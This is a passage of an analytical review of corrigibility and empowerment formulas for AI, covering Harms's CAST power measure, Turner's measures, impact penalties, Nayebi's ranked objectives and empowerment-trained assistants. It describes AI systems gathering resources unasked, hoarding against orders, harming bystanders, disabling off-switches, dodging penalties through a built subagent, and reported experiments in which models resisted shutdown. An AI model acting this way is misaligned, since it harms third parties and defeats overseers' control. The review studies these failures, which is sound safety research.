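The score is 50 for 3 dishes, 82 for 10 and 98 for 100. Each extra dish raises the score, but by less than the one before. Going from 3 dishes to 4 adds 10 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 2.

Servants who bring the right dish only 70% of the time, and otherwise bring one of the others at random, lower these figures:

| Dishes | Power if servants bring the right dish 70% of the time | Power if servants always bring the right dish |
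|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.5 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 68.3 | 98.0 |

Careless servants with ten dishes score higher than perfect servants with three. An AI with limited time might therefore score higher by adding dishes than by learning to follow orders properly, which is an odd result for a measure of corrigibility. The priorities reverse once the kitchen is large. With ten dishes, perfect service adds 27 points, while ninety more dishes add only 14.

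This is the enlarged-options argument again, since a larger menu can't make the best dish worse. The dish calculation adds the size of the effect and a ceiling. Harms limits values to between −100 and 100, so no amount of gathering can take Alice's power past 100. But the formula contains no penalty for effort or for breaking the law, so if gathering has no side effects on Alice, a gain of a hundredth of a point is enough for the formula to favor it.

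The similarity factor might slow the AI down by accident, because wealth changes people's values. Suppose Alice would have no power without the AI. Going from 100 dishes to 1,000 would then increase the formula's value only if it left her values at least 98.2% similar to what they would otherwise have been. This might stop the AI well short of 1,000 dishes, but it would protect only Alice's character and do nothing for the people whose dishes the AI had already taken.

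Harms's formula doesn't count losses to third parties. Suppose Alice and a neighbour can each make three dishes, which gives each a power of 50. If the AI moves the ingredients for two of the neighbour's dishes to Alice's kitchen, her power rises to 66.7 and the neighbour's falls to 0, because having only one dish leaves no choice. The AI's score rises by 16.7.

The AI can also raise its score by giving Alice direct control over the neighbour. Suppose the domain covers both dinners, so that Alice may have preferences about the neighbour's food as well as her own. If the neighbour has porridge every night, Alice can choose among three combinations of dinners, and her power is 50. If the AI lets her decide which of three dishes the neighbour gets, she can choose among nine combinations, and her power is 80. The score rises even if the real Alice has never thought about the neighbour's dinner.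 In this example, an Alice drawn from $Q$ is as likely to wish the neighbour well as ill, so the neighbour's interests cancel out and only Alice's control affects the score.

The formula gives the neighbour some indirect protection. If taking the neighbour's food would start a feud or land Alice in court, her power would fall, and the AI would take that into account. How much this helps depends on how well the neighbour can fight back.

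### What the AI does before it has an order

This would matter little if the AI waited for orders before gathering anything. Whether it waits depends on what it could still get after the order. If the servants can run to a well-stocked market once Alice has ordered, she can have any of 100 dishes even with an empty kitchen. Her power is already 98, so stocking the kitchen beforehand adds nothing. If the market is far away or might sell out, stocking the kitchen beforehand increases her power, so the formula scores waiting lower. An AI with a far-sighted POWER score hurries for the same reason when an opportunity might disappear.

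Harms's own analysis of the shutdown problem suggests the same thing. He divides the problem into three steps: the AI acts, the principal acts (perhaps by telling the AI to shut down), and the AI responds. Even if the AI knows that the principal almost certainly wants it to shut down, it doesn't do so in the first step, because it then couldn't respond to any other order the principal might give. Harms expects it to spend that step protecting the principal's values, helping the principal express them, and making itself more able to rearrange the world to suit many possible simple values. It shuts down once the principal tells it to.

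Harms counts this as a near-success, and for shutdown it is. But when the AI makes itself more able to rearrange the world, it is gathering resources without being asked, and this is part of the behaviour the formula is supposed to produce. How far the AI goes depends on how long the first step lasts and how capable it is.

Harms's simplest extension of the formula to several rounds of orders averages the score over all moments, weighting each equally. He worries that an AI maximizing this average might refuse to spend resources because the principal might want them later, and might be reluctant to shut down early because that would leave the principal without an obedient agent later.

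The same worry arises in the dish example. Suppose the kitchen restocks its ten dishes every day, and Alice may also order a feast that permanently uses up seven of them. Allowing the feast gives her eleven options and raises her power today from 81.8 to 83.3, but if she orders it, her power is 50 on every later day. If there is a 1 in 11 chance that she orders it, the expected loss is 2.9 points on each later day, compared with a gain of 1.5 points today. An AI that considers even one future day therefore refuses to serve the feast, hoarding Alice's food against her orders to preserve her power.

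As a remedy, Harms suggests that the AI estimate what time it is and give most of the weight to its principal's power at that moment. This removes the reasons to refuse the feast and to stock up for next year, but not the reason to stock up for the order that is about to come. Harms also considered smoothing the weight over a short period. He hoped the AI might then check with its principal before acting, but he acknowledged that this was wishful and didn't derive it.

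### The retraction

In 2024, Harms warned that the formula was certainly wrong somewhere and that putting it at the heart of training a powerful AI would be a grave mistake. He singled out the subtracted half as needing more thought. In 2025, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request, he found out how badly the formula failed, and he added a line to *0. CAST*, his overview of the proposal: "My attempted formalism failed catastrophically."

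The failure is easiest to see if Alice orders by handing in a complete list of how much she values each dish, and the AI can also tell what she really values. The menu includes poison, which every possible Alice rates at −100. The AI could serve poison whenever the list matches Alice's real values, and otherwise serve the highest-rated dish on the list.

In the first half of the formula, the list comes from Alice's values $v$, but the AI sees the random values $v'$. The two almost never agree, so the AI serves the best dish on the list, worth 50 on average with three ordinary dishes. In the subtracted half, the list and the values the AI sees both come from $v'$, so they always agree and the AI always serves poison, worth −100. The policy therefore scores 50 − (−100) = 150, while honest service scores 50. In real life, Alice's list agrees with her values, so the policy serves her poison every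 night.

Harms's version of the example concerns the universe rather than a dinner. When the principal's actions match their values, as they normally do, the formula rewards the AI for making the world as bad as possible according to the widest possible range of values. Harms expects such an AI to make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as it can into garbage, which would harm third parties along with the principal. The AI needs independent access to the principal's values to do this, so servants who know only the dinner order couldn't do the same.

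He considered two patches. The simpler one drops the subtracted half:

$$\text{power}'(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{v,v'\sim Q,\;a\sim P(A|x,v)\\ d\sim P(D|x,v',a)}}\big[v(d)\big]$$

This takes away the reward for poison, but Harms saw that it makes gathering power more attractive. If accumulating power would serve most possible values and the principal's words are ambiguous, the AI might accumulate power until somebody clarifies what the principal meant. The subtracted half of the original formula had discouraged this. Suppose every possible Alice rates a banquet at 60, and the servants serve it whatever she orders. The banquet scores 0 under the original formula, because she would have got it anyway, but 60 under the patched one. Most people would likewise rather have money and influence than not.

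The incentive to gather resources existed before the patch. In the dish calculation, the subtracted half of the formula was zero, so dropping it leaves $100(n-1)/(n+1)$ unchanged. The patch adds a reward for giving the principal things that most people like, whether or not the principal has any say.

The patched formula has another weakness, which Harms doesn't mention. It still draws Alice's list separately from the values the AI sees, so the two still almost never match. Servants who poison Alice whenever her list is truthful score 50, the same as honest servants. The patch stops rewarding the poisoning, but with values drawn this way it doesn't penalize it.

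Harms's second patch keeps a subtracted half but separately draws the order and the values the AI sees in that half too. He believed this would stop the AI from gaining anything useful from knowing the principal's values, but he found it complicated and didn't think it captured what power means. For the dishes it again gives $100(n-1)/(n+1)$. He eventually recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

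The forum commenter's repair, which would still let the AI gather resources for the user, multiplies the subtracted half of the formula by 0.5. With the rest of Harms's formula unchanged, this doesn't prevent the poisoning either, since the poisoning policy scores 50 + 50 = 100 and honest service scores 50. The repair would work if the first half also let the AI see Alice's real values, because poisoning her would then lower its score. But servants who ignored her orders and read her body language would then score as well as obedient ones, and Harms had put random values in the first half to rule that out.

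### "Only as directed"

Harms distinguished corrigibility from maximizing somebody's power. In 2024 he wrote that an AI with the plain goal of empowering its principal might first turn the principal into a superintelligence, whether or not the principal wanted this, and make the galaxy a dictatorship, and only then hand over the off switch. He added that the misalignment would be worse the more the principal disliked seizing power. He said that he loved lazy Sunday afternoons and expected an AI bent on empowering him to take that love away. He wanted an agent that is cautious and obedient, prefers reversible actions and stays within the scope of its instructions, and he regarded the formula as a sketch that did not yet capture these properties.

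When Potham and Harms claim that a CAST agent acquires resources only as directed, they are describing this intended agent. But their paper, which came out before the retraction, also proposes rewarding models in training with a formal measure of corrigibility, and cites Harms's formula for it. So it matters whether the formula matches the description of the intended agent.

The paper's appendix allows a direct check. It contains a long series of short stories for teaching a language model what corrigibility is, each with a verdict. (The stories use an invented word, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigibility" with ethics and long-term planning.) Three of them are about gathering resources without being asked:

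| What the AI does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It buys some of the principal's favourite foods, because a hungry principal is worse at correcting it | Not corrigible |
| The principal orders a video game, and the AI looks into new computer architectures that would give it more computing power | Not corrigible |
| It writes and designs things that could make the principal rich, so that the principal has more time to correct it | Corrigible |

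Under the formula, the agent has a reason to go shopping for groceries if the food gives the principal a fourth dish to choose from, because that raises the principal's power from 50 to 60. According to the story, however, a corrigible agent might suggest going to the shop but wouldn't go by itself.

The third story doesn't fit "only as directed" either. The AI decides by itself that large sums of money would help. It rejects trading stocks, selling services and stealing, because each might have unintended consequences, and settles on writing. It tells the principal at the next natural opportunity, and the principal then restricts it to theoretical research on certain subjects. Potham and Harms comment that "low-impact proactive work to accumulate resources" is acceptable. So the rule in the stories is closer to "prepare things for the principal, but don't act in the world on their behalf".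 A pile of manuscripts does third parties very little harm, and this rule may be better for them than the official one. But only the work's low impact protects them, and the formula has no term for impact.

The same appendix suggests testing whether an agent is corrigible by checking whether it is passing up obvious actions that would empower its operators more. For example, an AI that sees an empty fridge and stays at home instead of going out to buy food fails the test.

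When the principal has given an order, a corrigible AI treats other people's losses as something to report to the principal. In one quiz question, an AI ordered to maximize traffic flow finds a way of controlling the traffic lights that may make residential streets noisier. The correct answer is that it uses the method and tells its operators about the noise. In another, an AI trading shares for profit discovers an illegal way to get private information. The correct answer is that it asks its owner what to do, and refusing because hacking is illegal counts as wrong. The phrase "as directed" establishes who decides, but it gives the residents and other investors no protection beyond the owner's conscience. *0. CAST* concedes that a corrigible AI remains "extremely vulnerable to misuse".

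In two exchanges on the forum where he published the proposal, Harms explained what he thinks restrains a corrigible agent when it has no orders. One commenter imagined an agent that has to fetch a cup of coffee and starts collecting more coffee because that would make a spill less likely. The agent hides nothing, but people can't review all of its millions of decisions. Harms answered that fetching coffee matters to the agent only as far as it doesn't conflict with corrigibility, and he compared the agent's constraints to a whitelist. The agent starts by assuming that actions are bad, and its principal gradually clears some of them. Even curing cancer is bad by default, however sure the agent is that the principal wants it. The agent aims for the principal to be able to cure cancer if they choose to.

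The whitelist would ensure, or nearly ensure, that the agent acts "only as directed". An agent limited to actions its principal has cleared wouldn't collect coffee on its own initiative. But the whitelist isn't in the formula, and it is in tension with Harms's last point. Being able to cure cancer on request takes laboratories, data and money, so an agent that wanted its principal to have that ability would have a reason to get them ready before being asked. The whitelist has to override the agent's desire for its principal to have power, so it can't come from that desire.

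The other exchange was with a commenter who thought corrigibility could be added to any goal, so that there might be a corrigible paperclip-maker. Harms objected that an agent can always use the time, money, energy or computing power it would put into paperclips to become a little more transparent, cautious or obedient, and he challenged the commenter to name a situation in which this wasn't so. This is a good argument against paperclips, but it also raises a problem for his own proposal. If an agent can always use spare resources to become slightly more corrigible, then it has a reason to acquire more of them, and instrumental convergence applies to corrigibility as it does to other goals. The commenter instead proposed a constraint that the agent can fully satisfy, such as shutting down when told to. Once the agent has met the constraint, it needs no more resources for that purpose, though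 its other goals might still lead it to seek more.

Harms could reply that gathering resources is incautious, so an agent trying to be more cautious would do less of it. That seems right for factories and stock trading, but less clearly so for unclaimed money or computing power that the principal already owns and isn't using.

Harms has not shown that any formula has this caution built in. The 2025 retraction offers no replacement, and the two patches and the commenter's repair all still reward extra dishes. Turner's narrower measure, which counts only a person's control over the AI, comes closer to Harms's English definition. A formula for "only as directed" would have to give no credit for resources that the AI acquired without an order. It would also need a way to tell whether an order covers them, such as whether "make the house look nice" covers buying paint. In Harms's stories, the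 AI asks in such cases.

Harms now prefers to train on carefully chosen examples instead of an equation. He no longer trusts his earlier picture, in which small corrections steadily make a nearly corrigible AI more corrigible. Wilbin reports that Harms calls the whole agenda "extremely dangerous" and would rather slow AI development down. Harms told a commenter that an AI trained on examples like his would first memorize particular responses, then pursue a jumble of separate aims, and only with luck arrive at a single one. An AI that learned from the examples about groceries, computer architectures and manuscripts might conclude that it should wait for orders, or that it may gather whatever it likes as long as it does so quietly.

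## Measures that count only control over the AI, and penalties on side effects

Harms's formula rewards an AI for stocking the kitchen because it scores the principal's power over the world. One way to remove that reward is to score only the principal's power over the AI. In 2020 Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER, defined such a measure, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility. Another way is to keep the objective and penalize the AI for side effects.

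### Counting the policies a principal can install

Turner measures how much information the human's policy, or rule for acting, can carry into the AI's policy at a later time $n$:

$$\text{Corrigibility}_{\text{PM}} = \max_{p(\Pi^{H})} I\big(\pi^{H}_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t,\,\pi^{AI}_t\big)$$

Here $\pi^H_t$ is the human's current policy, $\pi^{AI}_t$ and $\pi^{AI}_n$ are the AI's current and later policies, and $s_t$ is the current situation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the policies the human can think of. This is the empowerment formula of Klyubin and colleagues, except that the message received is the AI's later policy instead of what the person later perceives.

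Suppose pressing a shutdown button replaces the AI's policy with one of staying off. The owner can then choose between two later policies, so the score is 1 bit. A menu that installs any of sixteen different policies scores 4 bits, and an AI that disables the menu reduces the score to 0. An AI that obeys sixteen spoken commands under a single unchanging policy gives its owner 4 bits of empowerment but also scores 0, because the commands change what it does but not its policy. Turner makes the same point about an AI that merely copies a person's movements.

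If the AI doubles the owner's bank balance or buys the field next door, the menu still has sixteen entries and the score is still 4 bits, so an AI maximizing this score would have no reason to do either.

Money raises the score only if it helps keep the owner able to choose from the menu. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hosting company will cut the owner off over an unpaid bill, leaving the AI stuck with an old policy that isn't on the menu. The score is then 3.6 bits. Paying the bill adds 0.4 bits, and any further money adds nothing. But the score also falls to 3.6 bits if there is instead a 10% chance that a court will install a policy of its own. The AI therefore has a reason to keep out a court that may be protecting the neighbours.

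The score also grows with the number of available policies. An AI with four possible actions in each of ten situations has $4^{10}$ possible policies, so an owner who can install any of them has a score of 20 bits. If the AI acquires a fifth action, say by opening a trading account, the score rises to 23.2 bits. Turner's model rules this out by fixing the situations and actions in advance, but a real AI can buy tools. The incentive to acquire new actions disappears if the owner can only choose from the sixteen-entry menu, because a new action doesn't raise the score until somebody adds an entry that uses it.

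None of this protects a third party when the principal orders the AI to harm them. If the sixteenth entry is "take the neighbour's units", an AI that installs it on request scores 4 bits, while one that refuses and keeps one of the other fifteen policies instead scores 3.91, so the measure slightly favours obeying.

Turner doesn't offer the measure as a solution and thinks a capable AI that maximized it would be unsafe. An AI that reliably installed the opposite of whatever its owner asked for could get the highest possible score, and so could one that killed its owner just before making the change they had requested.

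### Fixing the consequences as well

Harms's English definition covers more than Turner's measure, because the principal must also be able to fix the consequences of what the AI does. If the AI has the firm's old warehouse demolished on Monday and the owner reprograms the AI on Tuesday, the owner has full control over it but has still lost the warehouse.

An AI that is trying to keep its actions fixable could leave the warehouse standing, which requires no resources, or it could make sure the owner can afford to rebuild. If rebuilding costs 90,000 dollars, the second option gives the AI a reason to raise 90,000 dollars. The more the AI does, the more money it has to keep in reserve.

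Harms also counts inaction as a mistake, so the reserve would even have to cover buying out a rival who bought the field next door when the AI didn't bid for it. If the clause covered only the AI's actions, the reserve would stay in proportion to them, and an AI that had done nothing would need no reserve.

### A penalty on the AI's own power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that doesn't require designers to list the side effects they want to avoid. They call it attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main reward function $R$ and a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. Before each action, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary reward after acting with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing:

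$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where Scale is the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

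"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests the method in five small gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner in one, bumped into a person in another and disabled its own off-switch in a third. The other two tested whether the penalty itself caused bad behaviour, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to cancel the impact. A version of the penalised agent that planned several steps ahead behaved well in all five. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

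Turner and colleagues penalize both gains and losses in what the agent can do. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, because staying on increases what the agent can achieve and so carried no penalty. Penalizing gains also makes the method look promising against resource gathering, because an AI that gets richer incurs a penalty.

However, the penalty depends on what the AI could do, not on what its principal could do. Suppose the auxiliary functions are the eight goals of the two-household example, each worth 1 if the AI can attain it. The AI can spend its owner's 3 units, so it can attain 4 of the goals. It now has a chance to take the neighbour's 3 units and put them either in an account that it manages or in a safe that only the owner can open.

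| Could the AI still take the units later? | Where it puts them | Goals attainable after doing nothing | Goals attainable after taking the units | Penalty ÷ Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Account | 4 | 7 | 0.75 |
| No | Safe | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Yes | Account | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Yes | Safe | 7 | 4 | 0.43 |

These figures ignore the small loss from a one-step delay. In every row the neighbour loses everything and the owner gains 0.81 bits. When the opportunity is about to disappear, an AI serving its principal's power has the most reason to act without being asked, and using the safe then makes the penalty zero.

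Even the largest penalty in the table might not stop the AI. If the AI's main reward is its owner's power in bits, the gain of 0.81 outweighs the penalty, which is 0.50 at the paper's default λ of 0.67. The penalty would outweigh the gain only if λ were above 1.08.

A different set of auxiliary functions would help somewhat. In the gridworlds, each random function gave a number to every complete state of the grid, including whether the person was still there. Bumping into the person removed them, which closed off states the agent could otherwise have reached. Functions like these would probably produce some penalty for emptying the neighbour's store, even if the units went into the safe. But the penalty counts changes in either direction, so the AI would also be penalized for giving the neighbour 3 units that it couldn't get back.

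Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, described a related loophole in a forum post, *Appendix*. A robot wants to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor would give it the power to teleport, but the penalty makes it stay two moves away from them. It builds a second robot from parts within reach. Its own distance from an alcove doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. The second robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the button. One commenter called this kind of gap "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

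An owner with a safe is like the second robot, since the AI has given them power that doesn't count as the AI's own. If the AI could talk the owner into opening the safe, the units would count among the AI's resources again and the penalty would return. So the AI's penalty for making the owner richer is smallest when it has no influence over the owner.

The penalty is also the same whether or not the owner asked for the units. It discourages gathering them, even at the owner's request, when the AI keeps access to them, but it doesn't discourage gathering, requested or not, when the AI hands them all over before the opportunity disappears.

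### Ranking shutdown and low impact above the task

An AI that weighs a penalty against its task will accept the penalty if the task is valuable enough. Nayebi, in a version of his corrigibility paper for a AAAI workshop in January 2026, instead ranks five objectives, from highest to lowest: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of a higher objective.

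This works because the task's value has a limit, $B$. If that value lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1, the AI can gain at most 2 points from the task. With a weight of 21 on low impact, an impact of size 0.1 lowers the score by 2.1 points, which is more than any task can add. A principal's power measured in bits has no such limit in general, so a designer who made that power the task would have to cap it.

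Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, the best policy for this AI is always to propose an action and wait for the human's approval. Under this policy, the AI also leaves the off-switch as accessible as it would otherwise be, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. For games with several rounds, where the AI can create copies that inherit its objectives, he bounds the probability of a violation when the AI has learned the objectives imperfectly. For the human to benefit, they must also refuse any action they expect to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown must not be harmful on average.

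The result for several rounds requires the margins between objectives to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by $B$. The margin for low impact is always less than the weight on low impact, and $B_{\max}$ is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can be met only if the discount rate γ is below 1/9. The AI must then count the next round for less than a ninth as much as the current one, so the bound doesn't cover the far-sighted agents that have the most reason to gather resources. The guarantee that the human benefits over several rounds is narrower still. If the task's value can't exceed $B$, this guarantee requires the task to be worth the maximum in every round and the AI to make no errors.

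Nayebi argues that accumulating options is a bad strategy for his AI. The AI gains nothing from making the off-switch more accessible than it would have been anyway, and the low-impact objective penalizes other changes. The requirement to wait protects more directly against the AI gathering resources without being asked. If an AI following the best one-round policy saw a chance to take the neighbour's units, it could only propose taking them.

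If the owner approves, the AI takes the neighbour's holdings, unless the low-impact objective counts the neighbour's loss. Nayebi's examples of what that objective should preserve are the off-switch, the power supply and the AI's objectives. His proofs would still hold if a designer added the neighbour's holdings, because the listed items are features of the world and need not concern what the AI can do. In the longer 2025 version, Nayebi called corrigibility an "amoral" safety target, and the ranking itself gives no weight to people other than the human in charge.

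In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use a strict ranking instead of large weights. In their model, evading a shutdown instruction is infinitely worse than obeying it, so no amount of success at the task can make up for it. They also suggest that a company's standing instructions could outrank its users' requests in the same way.

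The paper's running example is a company's assistant that decides whether to refund a customer for a faulty product. The outcomes consist of the company's cash flow and whether the refund fits its returns policy. They leave out the customer's loss, so a perfect ranking of instructions would protect the customer only as far as the returns policy does.

Developers often try to establish a ranking in today's language models by stating it in the prompt. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, in which asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three 2025 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A user prompt telling them to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took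 priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that most of the models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's, than when it was in the user prompt. But Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These tests didn't involve resources or third parties, but they suggest that models may not follow a stated priority unless it is worded carefully.

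Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem come with a high "safety tax", meaning that the AI does its job less well. Nayebi's AI is less useful because it waits for approval before every action. An owner on holiday would have to keep checking their phone or come back to find nothing done. If the owner approves everything without looking, the neighbour is no safer than before.

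### Limits that also apply to orders

A limit protects the neighbour from an order only if it covers the neighbour and takes priority over the principal's wishes. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind, in which the AI first discards every action that breaks an active constraint and only then considers how well the remaining actions serve the user. The suggested constraints include legality, consent and the protection of third parties, though which of them are active depends on the context. If a constraint against taking other people's property were active, the AI would discard "take the neighbour's units" before considering its principal's wishes.

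*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) presents a small working example in which an AI has a task of its own and people around it sometimes ask for water. An action that harms nobody gets a grade of 1, failing to bring water in time gets 0.2, and giving someone poisoned water gets 0. The AI learns to predict the worst harm that each action would make unavoidable, and a veto removes actions graded below 0.5. If several people are affected, the lowest grade counts. When every action falls below 0.5, the AI may choose only from those with the highest grade.

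A penalty for harm can fail if the task becomes valuable enough, but the veto works however large the reward. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, which came from the water experiments and a second set in which the AI prepared things to say to people. The worlds are tiny, with 27 kinds of situation in the main one, and Balogh claims no guarantee outside the worlds specified in advance.

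Removing the AI's ability to look ahead led to avoidable failures. If someone will need water in two steps and the only water is poisoned, an AI that carries on with its own task harms nobody at that moment but leaves itself too little time to replace the water. Taking a resource that other people don't need yet causes the same kind of delayed harm. When the scheduling assistant books the last meeting room on Monday, the colleague who will need it on Thursday hasn't noticed any loss yet.

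Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. Balogh fixes the list of harms before training so that the AI can't change it, and the list contains only thirst and poison. An AI with that list would bring its owner's neighbour clean water on time but could still take all 3 of the neighbour's units, whether or not the owner had asked for them.

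## Gridworld experiments with an assistant, a user and a bystander

The neighbour's losses so far come from small invented calculations. Yang and colleagues, who described the manager's scheduling assistant, instead trained assistants in a simulated world where one person has an assistant and a bystander shares the space. Their training objective comes from earlier research on helping people whose goals the assistant doesn't know.

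### Empowering a user whose goal is unknown

An assistant usually helps by working out what a person wants and then pursuing it, so a wrong guess can do real damage. An assistant that aims to empower the person can instead make more outcomes available to them without knowing which one they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) traces this idea to a 2017 proposal by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules about empowerment, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high.

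In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned this into a training method by adding a measure of the human's empowerment to the assistant's reward. In their example, a robot that doesn't know where a person is heading calculates that opening two more doors would increase the person's empowerment. Computing empowerment exactly takes too long, so as a proxy the method simulates the person moving at random and scores a situation by how widely the end points vary. They tested the method with real users and acknowledged that it couldn't outperform an assistant that knew the user's goal.

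The proxy doesn't quite measure control. A person sliding on ice would score well because they would end up in many different places whatever they did.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to maximize the choice of another agent, the leader, meaning roughly how many states the leader can reach. Some of their estimates of choice look a fixed number of steps ahead. They judged the assistant by the reward the leader obtained in three environments where it depended on help. Choice doesn't account for which actions lead to which states, so a passenger whose driver picks destinations at random has a lot of choice by this measure.

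Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, went back to information and extended the horizon. Their assistant maximizes the human's effective empowerment, summed over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly drawn later time, with nearer times more likely. The average distance is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. Because the sum also covers every later situation, the assistant has a reason to act now to increase the human's later influence, so gathering resources in advance can be worthwhile.

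The method estimates the information by training two predictors of the future, one that uses the human's current action and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the difference between their predictions, so it is higher when knowing the human's action makes the future easier to predict.

In a gridworld with 2 obstacles, the new assistant did about as well as *AvE*. With more obstacles, up to 10, it did much better than *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the new assistant helped the simulated cook earn 91 points, against 69 with a random assistant and 5 with *AvE*. In another kitchen, it learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

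Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the human a certain average reward if the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and γ is close enough to 1. The guarantee covers only the human, because there is nobody else in the model.

They acknowledged that someone has to choose whom to empower. Their setting has one human, but they wrote that this human could equally stand for everybody other than the assistant, and that adapting the method to a single chosen person would be easy. Reversing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that minimizes someone's empowerment, which a politician might use against opponents. They also recognized that the objective can fail the person it is meant to help. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage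 that.

### Language models trained on a one-step horizon

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Its method, Empower, uses only existing programs. A second model estimates how predictable the text is after a random point in a program. Empower trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, about 80% in the simulations, and to stop there.

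The assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the next real decision to the programmer, because predictable text carries little information and typing it gives the programmer little influence over what the program becomes. Mathematically, this influence is effective empowerment with γ set to 0, which covers a single action by the human. Predictability gives only an upper limit on that influence, and unpredictable text, such as a variable name, isn't always important.

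With a simulated programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult problems by 192% on average over an assistant trained to copy the next stretch of human text. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more than an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. All the tests used competitive programming problems.

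Because the objective has such a short horizon, the assistant has hardly any reason to gather resources, and no third party is involved when one person is editing a file. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could create a power-seeking agent by training an assistant to empower itself, and say their focus on collaboration avoids that risk. They don't discuss an assistant that empowers its user at other people's expense.

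*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a different reason to train on empowerment. It examines preference models, which score an assistant's responses during training in place of human raters. On 360 prompts written to elicit responses that take over a user's judgement, a preference model sometimes gave such responses the higher score, possibly because people like them in the short term. Preference models that explicitly reward empowerment might correct this. But this would again be the user's empowerment, and an answer that leaves a user in charge of a plan could still be bad for the other people the plan affects.

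### A world with a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first raised the problem in a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, about caregiving, where a robot that empowers the person receiving care shares a home with relatives and other carers. Their full paper introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with an assistant, a bystander and a user, who is the principal.

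The main experiments use 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. A person who reaches their goal cell earns 1 point, and a new goal appears somewhere else. The user and the bystander score independently, so neither gains directly from the other's failure. The assistant can move the boxes, which block people's way. Both people follow A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and never change how they behave.

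The assistant learns by trial and error in 50-step episodes. At every step, its reward is the user's empowerment over the next 3 steps. It therefore learns to plan across an episode, although each reward covers only 3 steps. It has no access to either person's goal, and the bystander's empowerment isn't part of its reward.

The program that generates the layouts puts the user in a spot with few exits and places boxes next to the user. It keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. The user therefore has a lot to gain from help, and the bystander starts with a clear route that could be blocked. This is a sensible way to look for a problem, but the results can't show how often the problem would arise in an office or a hospital.

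To define the bystander's loss, Yang and colleagues add up a person's empowerment along the whole episode. If $E_B^H(s;\pi_A)$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over $H$ steps from state $s$ when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$, the total is

$$J_B(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A)\Big]$$

Bystander disempowerment is the amount by which this falls short of the total under a reference assistant, $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$:

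$$D_B=J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

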